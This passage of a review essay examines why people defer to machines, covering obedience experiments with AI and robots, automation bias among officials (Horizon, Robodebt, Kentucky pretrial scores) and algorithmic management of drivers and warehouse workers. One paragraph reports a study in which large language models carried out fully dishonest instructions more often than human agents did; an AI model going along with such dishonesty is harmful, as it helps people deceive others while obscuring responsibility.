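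Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed what people really believed. That is plausible, but participants did not record an opinion before hearing the AI, so we can't tell which of them changed their minds. If the reasons did persuade them, they were not obeying. The voice told nobody what to do, and people who accept an argument are responding to its content, not to a content-independent reason, which depends on who gave the directive. Still, people may be more easily impressed by a moral principle when they hear it from a machine that sounds impartial.

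### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What people were asked to do | Stakes | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | Follow an arbitrary rule | Up to $1.20 of real money | 977 Americans online | 64.3% followed ChatGPT's rule, 63.9% a person's |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Give electric shocks | Apparent pain to a stranger | 40 people in Poland | 90% fully obeyed the robot, 90% the professor |
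| World Economic Forum | Keep renaming files | Boredom | Laboratory volunteers | 46% obeyed the robot, 86% the human |
| Maj and colleagues | Keep renaming files | Boredom | Laboratory volunteers in Poland | 63% obeyed the robot, 75% the human |
| Lanz and colleagues | Follow unethical instructions | Wrongdoing at work, with real incentives in one experiment | 1,701 people in four experiments | Less adherence to the AI |
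| Xu and colleagues | Follow moral advice | Imagined time, effort or money | 1,642 people in China, including pilots | Less compliance with the AI, except when the donation did not count |
| Venerina and colleagues | Judge moral dilemmas | Disagreeing with others | 165 people in Russia | Bare AI weaker than a group, AI with reasons about as influential |

In the coins task, the person compared with the machine was an anonymous stranger with no standing to tell anyone what to do, while in the other studies it was usually a professor, an experimenter or a manager. People may therefore obey ChatGPT as readily as a stranger but less readily than a boss. The related coins study is some evidence against this, since people followed a stranger's rule about as often as an experimenter's. But the experimenters presented the rule in every case, which may have given the stranger's rule some of their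 authority.

The studies also differ in whether the human could see what people did and judge them for it. In the coins task, the person who chose the rule could not see who waited, and so could not make participants feel ashamed. Managers in the donation scenarios knew what employees gave, and the experimenter watched people rename files. Fear of being judged would explain why people obeyed a human more readily than a machine in those studies but not in the coins task. This seems the most promising explanation, but the studies differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it by repeating the coins task and telling some participants that the person or the AI would see what they did.

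The shock experiment fits less well, because the professor could judge people but got no more obedience than the robot. The ceiling effect may be hiding a difference, and physical presence may matter too. Doliński tested Milgram's procedure with 40 people in each of four conditions and found that they obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room. A robot that stands beside participants and repeats its orders may put pressure on them that an email from "Algorithm CSD300" does not.

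The moral content of the instruction could also matter, since people may accept a machine's decision about coins but think it shouldn't decide what is right. That would explain why people followed AI supervisors less than human ones on both unethical instructions and ethical advice, but not why they worked less for a robot on files that had no moral significance.

Finally, machines changed a great deal over the more than ten years these studies span. Participants in Manitoba met a small robot with a child's voice. Lanz and colleagues published their experiments in March 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, so most of their participants had probably never used a chatbot like it. By December 2025, many Americans had used one to plan meals or write emails. Familiarity may have made a rule from ChatGPT seem less strange, though attitudes to AI did not predict who followed its rule in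 the coins task.

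## Why do officials follow the computer over their own judgment?

Officials have better reasons to resist a machine than the volunteers in these experiments did. They have training, they often have legal power to decide for themselves, and their mistakes can ruin people. Yet for thirteen years, prison staff in Washington State relied on software that miscalculated sentences, and they released more than 3,200 people too early. The error came to light only because an assault victim's family noticed that the attacker was about to leave prison before the date set by the court.

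*Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, collects cases like this and explains them by "digital authority", a form of de facto authority. A digital system has this authority when people accept its messages out of trust and respect, or behave as if they did. Weggemans does not extend the concept to speed bumps, which slow drivers down without giving them a message.

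### Parking officers and airport staff

Parking enforcement shows how officials can gradually lose the means to check a computer's output. Officers once walked a few streets and remembered which cars had been there too long. From the 1930s they could read a parking meter, and later a printed ticket behind the windscreen. With newer systems, the driver types a registration number into a machine or a phone app and gets no printed ticket, so officers have only their handheld computers to look at.

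Many cities now use scan cars, which read more than 1,000 number plates an hour and check them against a database of payments. An official at a desk reviews the alerts and either issues a fine or sends a colleague on a scooter to look. Each change made enforcement cheaper. But if a driver has paid and the database is wrong, there is no longer any evidence of the payment on the street.

Some airport staff followed the computer despite plenty of evidence that it was wrong. The United States screens passengers against a terrorist watch list, which also catches people whose names resemble a suspect's. Weggemans describes an airline pilot, James Robinson, who was certified to carry a gun in the cockpit but could not get onto his own plane. Airline employees refused to let federal air marshals board flights that the marshals were supposed to protect. In Florida, an 18-month-old girl had to leave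 a plane because the system had flagged her as a terrorist. Some security staff admitted that they had acted against their own judgment.

### How the computer's answer becomes the default

Officials start by presuming that the system knows more than they do. Few users have seen the data or the calculations, but they assume that somebody could give good reasons for the result if asked. People trust a doctor's diagnosis in much the same way. Labels strengthen the presumption. In a 1996 experiment that Weggemans describes, researchers showed people news and comedy clips either on an ordinary television or on sets labelled as specialist news and entertainment televisions. Viewers rated the same clips more highly on the "specialist" sets.

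Officials also follow the computer because they cannot easily check its answer. Weggemans uses the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven's term "epistemic niche" for a job in which people have to decide quickly and have little information except what is on the screen. Air traffic controllers work in one because they cannot see the altitude of a distant plane. Other officials could check the answer but have no time. After Washington discovered its error, the governor ordered staff to calculate release dates by hand, which was slow and could produce mistakes of its own.

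Finally, officials have to justify departing from the output but not following it. Overruling the system may mean filling in a reason or persuading a supervisor. Weggemans adds that users may suspect that their resistance is logged and that ignoring the system could get them into trouble.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an official expects 10 units of blame for wrongly overruling the computer, but only 2 for following it when it is wrong, because everyone will blame the software. Overruling also costs 1 unit of paperwork. If *p* is the chance that the computer is wrong, overruling it is worthwhile for the official only if

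2*p* > 10(1 − *p*) + 1

which means that *p* has to be above about 92 per cent. An official who cared only about deciding correctly, and thought both mistakes equally bad, would overrule the computer whenever *p* was above 50 per cent.

This last step best explains the Florida case. Anyone can see that a toddler is not a terrorist, but an employee who let her fly instead of removing her would have broken a security procedure.

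Weggemans counts both an official who trusts the system and one who only fears the log as responding to digital authority. The concept is therefore broad and blurs Hart's distinction between accepting a rule and fearing punishment. Weggemans acknowledges that much of the work relies on anecdotes and desk research. Journalists report on the child who had to leave the plane, but not on the employees who ignored a ridiculous alert, so the cases cannot show how often officials defer.

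### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output against the evidence. Psychologists who study it distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. The prison staff in Washington made an error of commission. A parking officer who walks past a car blocking a fire exit because the handheld computer shows nothing makes an error of omission. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject automated advice even when it is better than the alternatives.

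*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews earlier studies, which found that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance and that having to answer to other people reduces it. People also make more errors of overreliance with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether this happens in public decisions. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, which is evidence against the idea that people have a particular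 weakness for machines.

The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it is an alternative to automation bias as an explanation of harmful decisions. Officials who adhere selectively use the computer's output when it agrees with a prejudice and disregard it otherwise, rather than deferring to it.

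The third experiment tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and civil servants may also have known which answer would look good.

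These experiments are better evidence than anecdotes, but they answer a fairly narrow question. They test whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, so people who trusted both equally, and too much, would show no automation bias. Participants also did not have to persuade a supervisor or worry about their decisions being logged. The results therefore count against the idea that officials especially revere computers, but they leave open whether officials follow computers because overruling them is troublesome.

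### Does training help?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 future army officers at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Recording the first answer showed when advice led someone to abandon a correct judgment and when someone rejected advice that would have helped.

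Cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers had thought cadets might defer more, because modern war puts officers under pressure to decide fast, or less, because cadets learn about military technology and expect to depend on it in combat.

Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training probably helped but say they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets the course director invited completed the survey. The public had also taken it earlier, when people had less experience with AI. A 12-minute survey is also very different from a decision under fire. Still, the result suggests that automation bias is not a fixed feature of human psychology.

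Real military cases are harder to interpret. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Weggemans, the ship's Aegis combat system wrongly identified the airliner as an attack plane, and crews on nearby ships deferred to it although their own radar had correctly shown a civilian flight. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis identified the plane correctly and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. The first account describes automation bias and the second describes algorithm aversion. The US Navy's investigation fits the second account better, since it found that the system's recorded data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported it descending. When experts can disagree this much about a famous case, a list of disasters is a poor guide to which error is more common.

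### When officials overrule the computer

Judges in Kentucky would probably have treated defendants more fairly if they had followed the computer. A 2011 law required them to consult a risk score before deciding whether to hold defendants until trial. If they had followits recommendations, they would have released 90 per cent of defendants without requiring money. Weggemans, citing research by Megan Stevenson, reports that they released less than a third this way. The overall release rate rose slightly at first, but within a few years it was lower than before the law. Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to overrule the recommendation and set harsher conditions for black defendants than for similar white defendants.

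So if judges had followed the score, they would have jailed fewer people before trial and treated similar defendants more alike. Whether that would have been better overall depends on which outcomes one counts. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crimes before trial rose along with releases, and that the law had no effect on racial gaps in detention once she accounted for regional trends. Judges didn't follow every recommendation, so the effects of doing so are unknown.

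The judges resisted largely because they did not assume the system knew more than they did. In one survey, fewer than 10 per cent of responding judges thought such tools predicted crime better than judges did. Judges also learn to value their independence, and Kentucky's Supreme Court told them in an order that the guidelines did not limit their discretion.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes a more encouraging example from an American child-abuse hotline, where a software fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff used the scores to decide which calls to investigate, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overruling the system required a supervisor's approval. They probably noticed the errors because they could also read the families' records and did not have to rely on the scores alone.

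Knowing the system also helps officials overrule it. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computer report five American missiles on their way, with the message "high reliability". He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he had written the system's operating manual and knew its faults. Even so, he later called his decision a 50-50 guess.

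### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most post office branches, had neither Petrov's knowledge nor the judges' power to overrule the computer. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office held subpostmasters personally liable for shortfalls in their accounts, but faults in Horizon made the accounts show shortfalls when no money was missing.

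Jo Hamilton ran a village Post Office branch in Hampshire. She watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double on the screen while she followed instructions from the Post Office's helpline. She could not find the cause, and later pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

An old rule of evidence made such prosecutions much easier. Under English common law, courts presume that a mechanical instrument was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Parliament reversed this for computers in 1984, when section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required the prosecution to show that a computer had been operating correctly (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*).

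The Post Office objected to that requirement. In a 1995 letter to the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, it wrote that it would find prosecution difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. In 1997 the commission recommended repealing section 69. The repeal took effect in 2000, and courts again presumed that computers worked properly.

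PoliticalBetting's *What did Parliament do?* (2023), a very critical account, argues that the responsible minister treated the change as trivial. It says he seemed to assume that a presumption suited to traffic lights and speedometers would also suit complex corporate systems. The comparison is poor because every driver at a junction can see that a traffic light has stuck on red, whereas a fault in Horizon could appear as missing money at a single branch, which looks like theft.

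Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon evidence, the Law Gazette reports. The courts presumed that the computer was right. Defendants could in theory rebut this presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence they needed was unlikely to be available without access to the computer system, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. The law thus gave Weggemans's mechanism official form by requiring defendants to justify disagreeing with a computer they could not check.

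In 2019 a civil court found that Horizon contained software errors that could cause apparent shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, described bankruptcies, broken families and at least 13 suicides that may have been connected with the scandal.

Judges and juries may have deferred to Horizon in good faith, but automation bias does not fully explain the Post Office's conduct. The inquiry found that senior people there knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors. Yet the organisation, which had money and a reputation to protect, went on insisting that the system's data was accurate.

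Unlike Horizon, the software behind Australia's Robodebt scheme did what officials had designed it to do. It calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income over fortnights, which was unlawful and produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. Better testing might have exposed Horizon's faults, but it would not have exposed this one because the error was in the design.

The British government was slow to reconsider the presumption. It once told Parliament it had "no plans to review" the rule, a statement that the barrister Paul Marshall attacked in *UK government failings on computer evidence risk more miscarriages of justice*. The Ministry of Justice later asked for evidence on possible reform (Legal Cheek, *Legal presumption in spotlight*). In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting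 computer evidence in criminal trials (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). The presumption survived a House of Lords debate on 10 March, in which one member called it an "absurdity" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Punishment has also been slow. At the end of November 2026 the police were still investigating and had focused on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

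### Where the responsibility goes

When officials follow a computer, someone else has usually made part of the decision already. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how decisions shifted from officials to software, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets people and judges their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters the facts into a computer, which guides the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff mostly build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

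Parking enforcement is still at screen level in a city where an official reviews each scan, and has reached system level in one that posts fines automatically. People still exercise discretion in both cities. A programmer who decides how the software should recognise a valid payment makes that decision for every driver at once, much as the locksmith in Berlin did for every tenant. Few drivers will ever meet the programmer, who may not think of the work as making law.

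This can happen without anyone meaning to avoid blame. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham use the term "agency laundering" for when someone does avoid blame by letting a technology or process obscure their responsibility. The chapter on it in *The Responsibilities of Agents* (2021) begins with a university department head who wants to abolish a subject but fears its teachers' anger. The head appoints a committee of people who are certain to abolish it, and when the teachers complain, tells them it was the committee's decision.

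On their definition, people launder their agency if they meet five conditions:

1. They are morally responsible for some matter.
2. They give another person, process or system a part in causing what happens.
3. They present it as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. This obscures their own part in the outcome.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what they are responsible for.

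The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. A department head who honestly wants colleagues to decide can appoint the same committee without laundering anything, because the appointment is the only decision the head has to explain.

The philosophers judged that the schools in Houston, Texas, met all five conditions. The district used software called EVAAS to identify ineffective teachers and dismissed some of them based on its scores. It defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress. But most studies reviewed by the American Statistical Association found that teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores, so a reliable measure of progress can still be a poor measure of teaching. The teachers therefore got a misleading explanation for their dismissal. The Post Office seems to fit the definition too, since it chose to prosecute and then presented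 Horizon's figures as if they were conclusive.

Officials can use a score without shifting responsibility onto it. A Wisconsin court used COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when it sentenced Eric Loomis. The state's Supreme Court allowed this but held that the score could not determine a sentence and that judges had to explain their decisions on other grounds. Rubel and colleagues argue that the ruling kept responsibility with the court. It at least gives a defendant someone to question, although a judge can be swayed by the score and then justify the sentence on other grounds.

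Laundering concerns how people explain a decision afterwards, but handing a task to a machine can also change what they decide to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid participants more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent were when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report. When they could instead set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than 80 per cent cheated to some extent.

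People cheated much more when they did not have to spell out the lie, so the machine alone does not explain this pattern. The participants were playing for small sums, and none was running a public service. But an agency that sets a target for recovering debts and leaves software to find the debtors could similarly get a result that its managers would hesitate to order explicitly.

Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions for either human agents or large language models. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the humans did, even though the humans would have earned money by complying. Clerks sometimes refuse to do what their managers want, and a manager who replaces them with software may meet less resistance.

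## How do algorithms direct workers, and what makes workers comply?

Software now directs millions of workers, and most of them have much less power to overrule it than a judge in Kentucky has. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or dismiss workers. The term comes from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of drivers for Uber and Lyft, two American companies whose phone apps match passengers with people driving their own cars. A few managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers because software did most of the daily supervision.

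### Six ways to control a worker

Any employer has to tell workers what to do, check how well they do it, and give them a reason to cooperate. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, call these direction, evaluation and discipline, following work by Richard Edwards. They reviewed research from several fields and found that employers use algorithms in two ways for each purpose.

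Employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending what to do. Food-delivery platforms restrict couriers to the shifts and orders that appear in the app, and couriers do not know what else is available. Recommendations steer workers but leave the choice to them. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer messages from people in distress, used software to suggest which messages to answer first. In the software's analysis, the word "ibuprofen" predicted an emergency far better than the word "suicide" did. Volunteers' response time to the people at highest risk fell from 120 seconds to 39.

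Evaluation consists of recording and rating. The delivery company UPS recorded its drivers' work in enough detail to calculate that saving one minute per driver per day could be worth almost $15 million. Care.com, a website where families look for carers, gave a "CarePro" label to workers who kept a high star rating and answered 75 per cent of messages within 24 hours. It also showed these workers' profiles more prominently.

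Algorithms discipline workers by replacing them and by rewarding them. Upwork, a website for freelancers, closed the accounts of people who regularly submitted proposals but never won any work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, most jobs paid an average of $1 to $2 an hour, but a few paid as much as $10 to $20. Workers took these "jackpot" jobs quickly, so they had a reason to pass up modest pay and keep watching for one.

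Factories and offices did all six things before they had algorithms. Kellogg and colleagues argue that software differs because it collects more data, responds immediately, adjusts to what people do, and is hard to understand. Workers can see an assembly line that sets their pace, but software is harder to understand because companies keep their methods secret, few workers have the training to follow them, and even experts cannot fully explain some machine-learning systems.

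### A driver's shift

Ride-hailing drivers encounter most of these mechanisms in a single evening's work. Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers in 13 American cities. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, interviewed seven Uber drivers and analysed about 1,350 items, mainly from online driver forums. Drivers who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers. The companies also change their rules often, so the following account describes a driver's shift as it was in about 2015.

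Uber drivers start work by switching on the app, and nobody tells them when or where to do it. In a survey that Uber commissioned, 85 per cent of drivers agreed that flexibility was a major reason for doing the work.

Soon the phone makes a sound and shows a request. The driver sees the passenger's name, rating and location, but not the destination or the fare, and has about 15 seconds to accept. The driver can refuse only by letting the time run out. One driver told Lee and colleagues that the map was zoomed in so far that it was hard to recognise an unfamiliar place in time.

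Much of the compliance at this step occurs because drivers don't know what a trip will pay, so they accept trips they would otherwise refuse. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 per cent of the remaining $4, so the driver got at most $3.20, before paying for petrol. A driver in Raleigh complained of driving for 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. However, hiding the destination can stop drivers from discriminating against passengers going to certain neighbourhoods.

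A request that drivers are free to decline is an offer, but Uber's use of acceptance rates made its requests much more like directives. Uber required drivers to accept a high share of requests, such as 80 or 90 per cent, and those who fell short risked "deactivation", or losing access to the app. The software counted all refusals equally, including those of women drivers who turned down men without profile photographs at night. Uber also offered selected drivers a guaranteed hourly wage, such as $22, typically on condition that they accepted 90 per cent of requests, completed a trip every hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of each hour. Drivers accepted requests mainly to protect their pay.

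Belief in the rule matters most when a request is inconvenient. One driver in Lee and colleagues' study sometimes went as far as 17 miles to collect a passenger, reasoning that few other drivers were out and nobody was closer. Another refused a distant request because the map showed three cars near the passenger, and he assumed the system had made a mistake. The assignment may have been correct, because the software considered more than distance, but nobody had told the driver that. Both drivers accepted that the nearest car should go and checked the assignment against that rule. In Raz's terms, the app had less authority over them than a red light has over the driver at 3 a.m., because they were still weighing the reasons for themselves.

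Between trips, the driver can look at a map that colours the areas where fares are temporarily higher because many passengers want rides. This "surge" map is an incentive, but more than half of the drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed were not influenced by it. Surges sometimes appeared and disappeared within seconds, and the fare depended on the passenger's location, not the driver's. A driver who went to an area where fares were 3.5 times the normal rate could get a passenger from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times. Unlike the subpostmasters with Horizon, drivers could compare the screen with what happened on the street, and experienced drivers advised new ones not to chase the surge.

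When a driver tries to stop for the night, Uber may display the message "Are you sure you want to go offline?" and say that demand is very high. Rosenblat and Stark found that Uber often used the same language for measured and predicted demand, so drivers could not tell how far to trust the messages. Even so, some kept working when seriously fatigued because of the prospect of pay.

Passengers rate each trip from one to five stars. To avoid dismissal, drivers needed an average of about 4.6 over their last 500 rated trips, though the threshold varied by city. At 4.6, a driver needs nine five-star ratings to offset a single one-star rating. Even a four-star rating, which means "good", moves a driver closer to dismissal. Drivers handed out bottled water and sweets, and some put up signs explaining that four was a failing grade. Fear of losing work explains much of this effort, although some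 drivers were proud of a score like 4.98. Others complied without believing that the ratings measured good service. They became indifferent once they were safely above the threshold, partly because they thought the ratings depended too much on traffic jams and drunk passengers.

Deactivation is a constraint because a deactivated driver receives no requests to accept. Some drivers received deactivation notices after low ratings on their previous 25 or 50 trips. Those who complained to Uber by email usually got standard replies, and some called the support staff "Uber's robots".

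### Pace targets in warehouses

Warehouse workers have fewer decisions to make than drivers. In one large company that Kellogg and colleagues describe, workers carried handheld scanners and could see throughout the day whether they were meeting their targets. The software recorded events such as late arrivals and searches of the wrong bin, and turned them into a score. If a worker's score stayed too low, the software alerted a manager, who redirected the worker.

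In Amazon's large warehouses, an algorithm assigned items to whatever shelves had space instead of keeping similar items together. Workers could not rely on their own knowledge to find items, so they had no way to find them when the system broke down. This lack of information acts almost like a physical constraint. A worker who thinks the pace is unreasonable still has to go to the shelf the system indicates.

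Pay is the other main reason to comply. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, the management researcher Lindsey Cameron notes that Amazon's wages are high, especially for rural areas, and that some companies' software can dismiss people who miss their quotas. Workers' belief in the target seems to matter less. However, Kellogg and colleagues cite evidence that workers may treat their output as a game when a device counts it in real time. They may then work harder without anyone ordering them to and without deciding how much effort the job deserves.

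### How common is it?

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend heavily on whom researchers ask. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. According to its report, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of American managers said their firms had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. The definition is very broad and includes software that only collects data about workers, even if a human makes every decision.

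Surveys of workers produce much lower figures. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, surveyed people in every EU country in 2024 and 2025. Its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) found that 24 per cent of workers had their schedules set automatically, 21 per cent had their tasks set automatically, and 37 per cent had their hours monitored. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), the newest large study, used a 2024 survey and found that a computer program monitored the performance of 19 per cent of employees, allocated tasks to 18 per cent and set the hours of 10 per cent.

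The two European surveys report similar results for tasks but not for schedules. The gap may be due to differences in wording or to Eurofound including only employees. Workers may also not know the answer, because delegation to an automated system can be less visible in an office than at a traffic light. In UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, a union survey mostly of technology and telecommunications workers, 34 per cent did not know whether their workplace was introducing such tools.

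Few people work under as much automated control as ride-hailing drivers. The Joint Research Centre found that only 2 per cent of EU workers were subject to all the main types of digital monitoring and algorithmic management. But close surveillance is normal for people who work through online platforms. Three-quarters of those surveyed for Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reported constant time tracking, and half reported screen monitoring.

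### Effects on stress, autonomy and output

Eurofound found that employees managed by software reported more intense work and more "job strain" (demands that exceed the resources for meeting them). Monitoring had the clearest link to poor well-being. Among people with job strain, those under automated monitoring reported more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family, but automated scheduling seemed to ease the effects of strain slightly. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show that software caused the strain. Employers may be more likely to install monitoring where work is already intense.

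The pattern also varies by country. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, linked some forms of automated management to less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in Central and Eastern Europe. Results in Western Europe were generally neutral. They attribute the difference to labour market institutions, which is plausible, although countries also differ in their industries and perhaps in the software that firms buy. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* similarly reports that the harm in Nordic countries is smaller if workers have real influence over company decisions. TUAC represents trade unions, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

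The evidence on injuries is poor. In a Eurofound survey, employees under algorithmic management reported facing more physical risks, but their perceptions cannot show whether pace targets cause more injuries.

Evidence on output is also weaker than the wide use of these tools would suggest. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions, but they were judging their own work. The fall in response times at Crisis Text Line is more concrete evidence, but it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, which cannot rule out other causes.

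Milanez, an OECD researcher, ran a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturers, using a simulated management system that could be adjusted to change both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Although they were judging a simulation, their agreement suggests that employers do not always have to choose between output and tolerable work.

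### How workers resist

Drivers who understood the software could often avoid assignments they didn't want. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees knew that Lyft searched a wider area for passengers the longer a driver had been waiting, and so switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Drivers who wanted a break without losing an hourly bonus parked among other drivers, so that the software would send requests to somebody else.

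Some drivers decline several trips in a row to try to push up surge fares. One driver can do little this way, but a group that logs off together should have more effect, because fares rise when there are too few cars. Uber's support staff warned one driver that cancelling a trip to wait for a surge could lead to deactivation if passengers complained again.

Drivers also collect evidence. Uber once halved a Texas driver's fare after a passenger complained about an inefficient route. The driver sent Uber a dashboard video of the very drunk passenger giving turn-by-turn directions, and Uber restored the money. Drivers use forums to warn each other about bad passengers and swap advice on ratings. Gig workers who helped Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2022) design better systems suggested, among other ideas, pooling drivers' data.

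Workers who resist an algorithm's recommendations can lose their jobs. Kellogg and colleagues describe salespeople at a telecommunications company whose software recommended which customers to approach. The salespeople worked on commission, could not see the reasons for the recommendations, and often disagreed with them. They only pretended to follow the advice, and the company eventually fired many of them.

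Drivers in California argued in a class action that they were Uber's employees, not independent contractors. Uber answered that it made its money "from licensing software", which would make the drivers its customers. The case challenged the whole relationship between Uber and its drivers, which drivers could not change by switching the app off and on.

### Workers who prefer the software

Some workers like being managed by software, or at least prefer it to human managers. A driver in Seattle told Rosenblat and Stark that she approved of the app recording every route, because it discouraged drivers from cheating passengers by taking longer routes. Briarpatch's *Resisting Uber's rhetoric*, a review of Rosenblat's later book, observes that drivers may enjoy not having to grovel to a boss. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the fear of being judged seemed stronger with a human supervisor, which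 suggests a reason for this preference.

Software can also reduce unfair treatment. Kellogg and colleagues cite a study of online freelancing in which clients initially discriminated against workers from poorer countries. Once the platforms published data on work quality, these workers could overcome that bias. Another study found that employers who used algorithms to settle disputes could follow due process more closely than those who relied on personal relationships.

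But ratings can bring prejudice back in. Customers may mark workers down because of their race or sex, and they do not have to answer for it as a manager might. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly thought the tools made decisions less biased, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase in bias.

People also compare an app with whatever they had before. One driver in Lee and colleagues' study, who also drove a taxi, preferred the taxi company's system because it showed all requests and let drivers choose among them. He had learned which areas produced airport trips on Thursday afternoons, and Uber's automatic assignment made that knowledge much less useful.

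### Consent or dependence?

Cameron argues that algorithmic management produces consent, by which she means enthusiastic compliance. In a typical shift, she says, a driver completes about a dozen rides but interacts with the software more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions involve a small but real choice, such as whether to take a ride, follow the suggested route or talk to the passenger.

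Knowledge at Wharton describes two "games" that Cameron observed drivers playing. In the relational game, drivers try to please passengers and enjoy watching their ratings. In the efficiency game, they try to finish trips quickly at the highest pay, distrust the app, keep their own records and sometimes manipulate the algorithm. Cameron (2024) argues in *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* that both following the system's suggestions and evading them produce consent, because drivers feel in control either way. They also stay online, which the company needs.

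Unlike a simple story of coercion, Cameron's account explains why many drivers enjoy the work. But if obeying the software and outwitting it both count as consent, it is hard to see how a driver could show a lack of consent except by quitting. Many did quit; by Uber's own figures, almost half of the drivers who started in 2013 were no longer active a little over a year later.

The other explanation is that drivers comply because they need the money. People who rely on Uber for most of their income have to work long days and drive at peak hours, even if the app lets them choose their hours. Cameron's evidence partly supports this. She says that most drivers enjoy the job "or at least think it's better than their alternatives", and those who only think it's better may have poor alternatives. In another interview, she told Wharton that gig work gives people needed income and a sense of dignity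 but often pays less than the minimum wage.

Companies' promises may bring people into the work without keeping them there. Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) found in *Selling the self* that platforms attract workers with stories of self-empowerment and entrepreneurship that seldom match the workers' experience. None of the drivers Rosenblat and Stark interviewed thought driving for Uber made them entrepreneurs.

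Dependence cannot fully explain compliance, however. Of Lee and colleagues' 21 drivers, 19 drove part-time, and several cared at least as much about meeting people as about earning money. Drivers in this group still felt pressure to accept requests and worried about their ratings. The most direct way to compare the two explanations would be to measure how much more readily people comply when they have no other income, but nobody seems to have done this.

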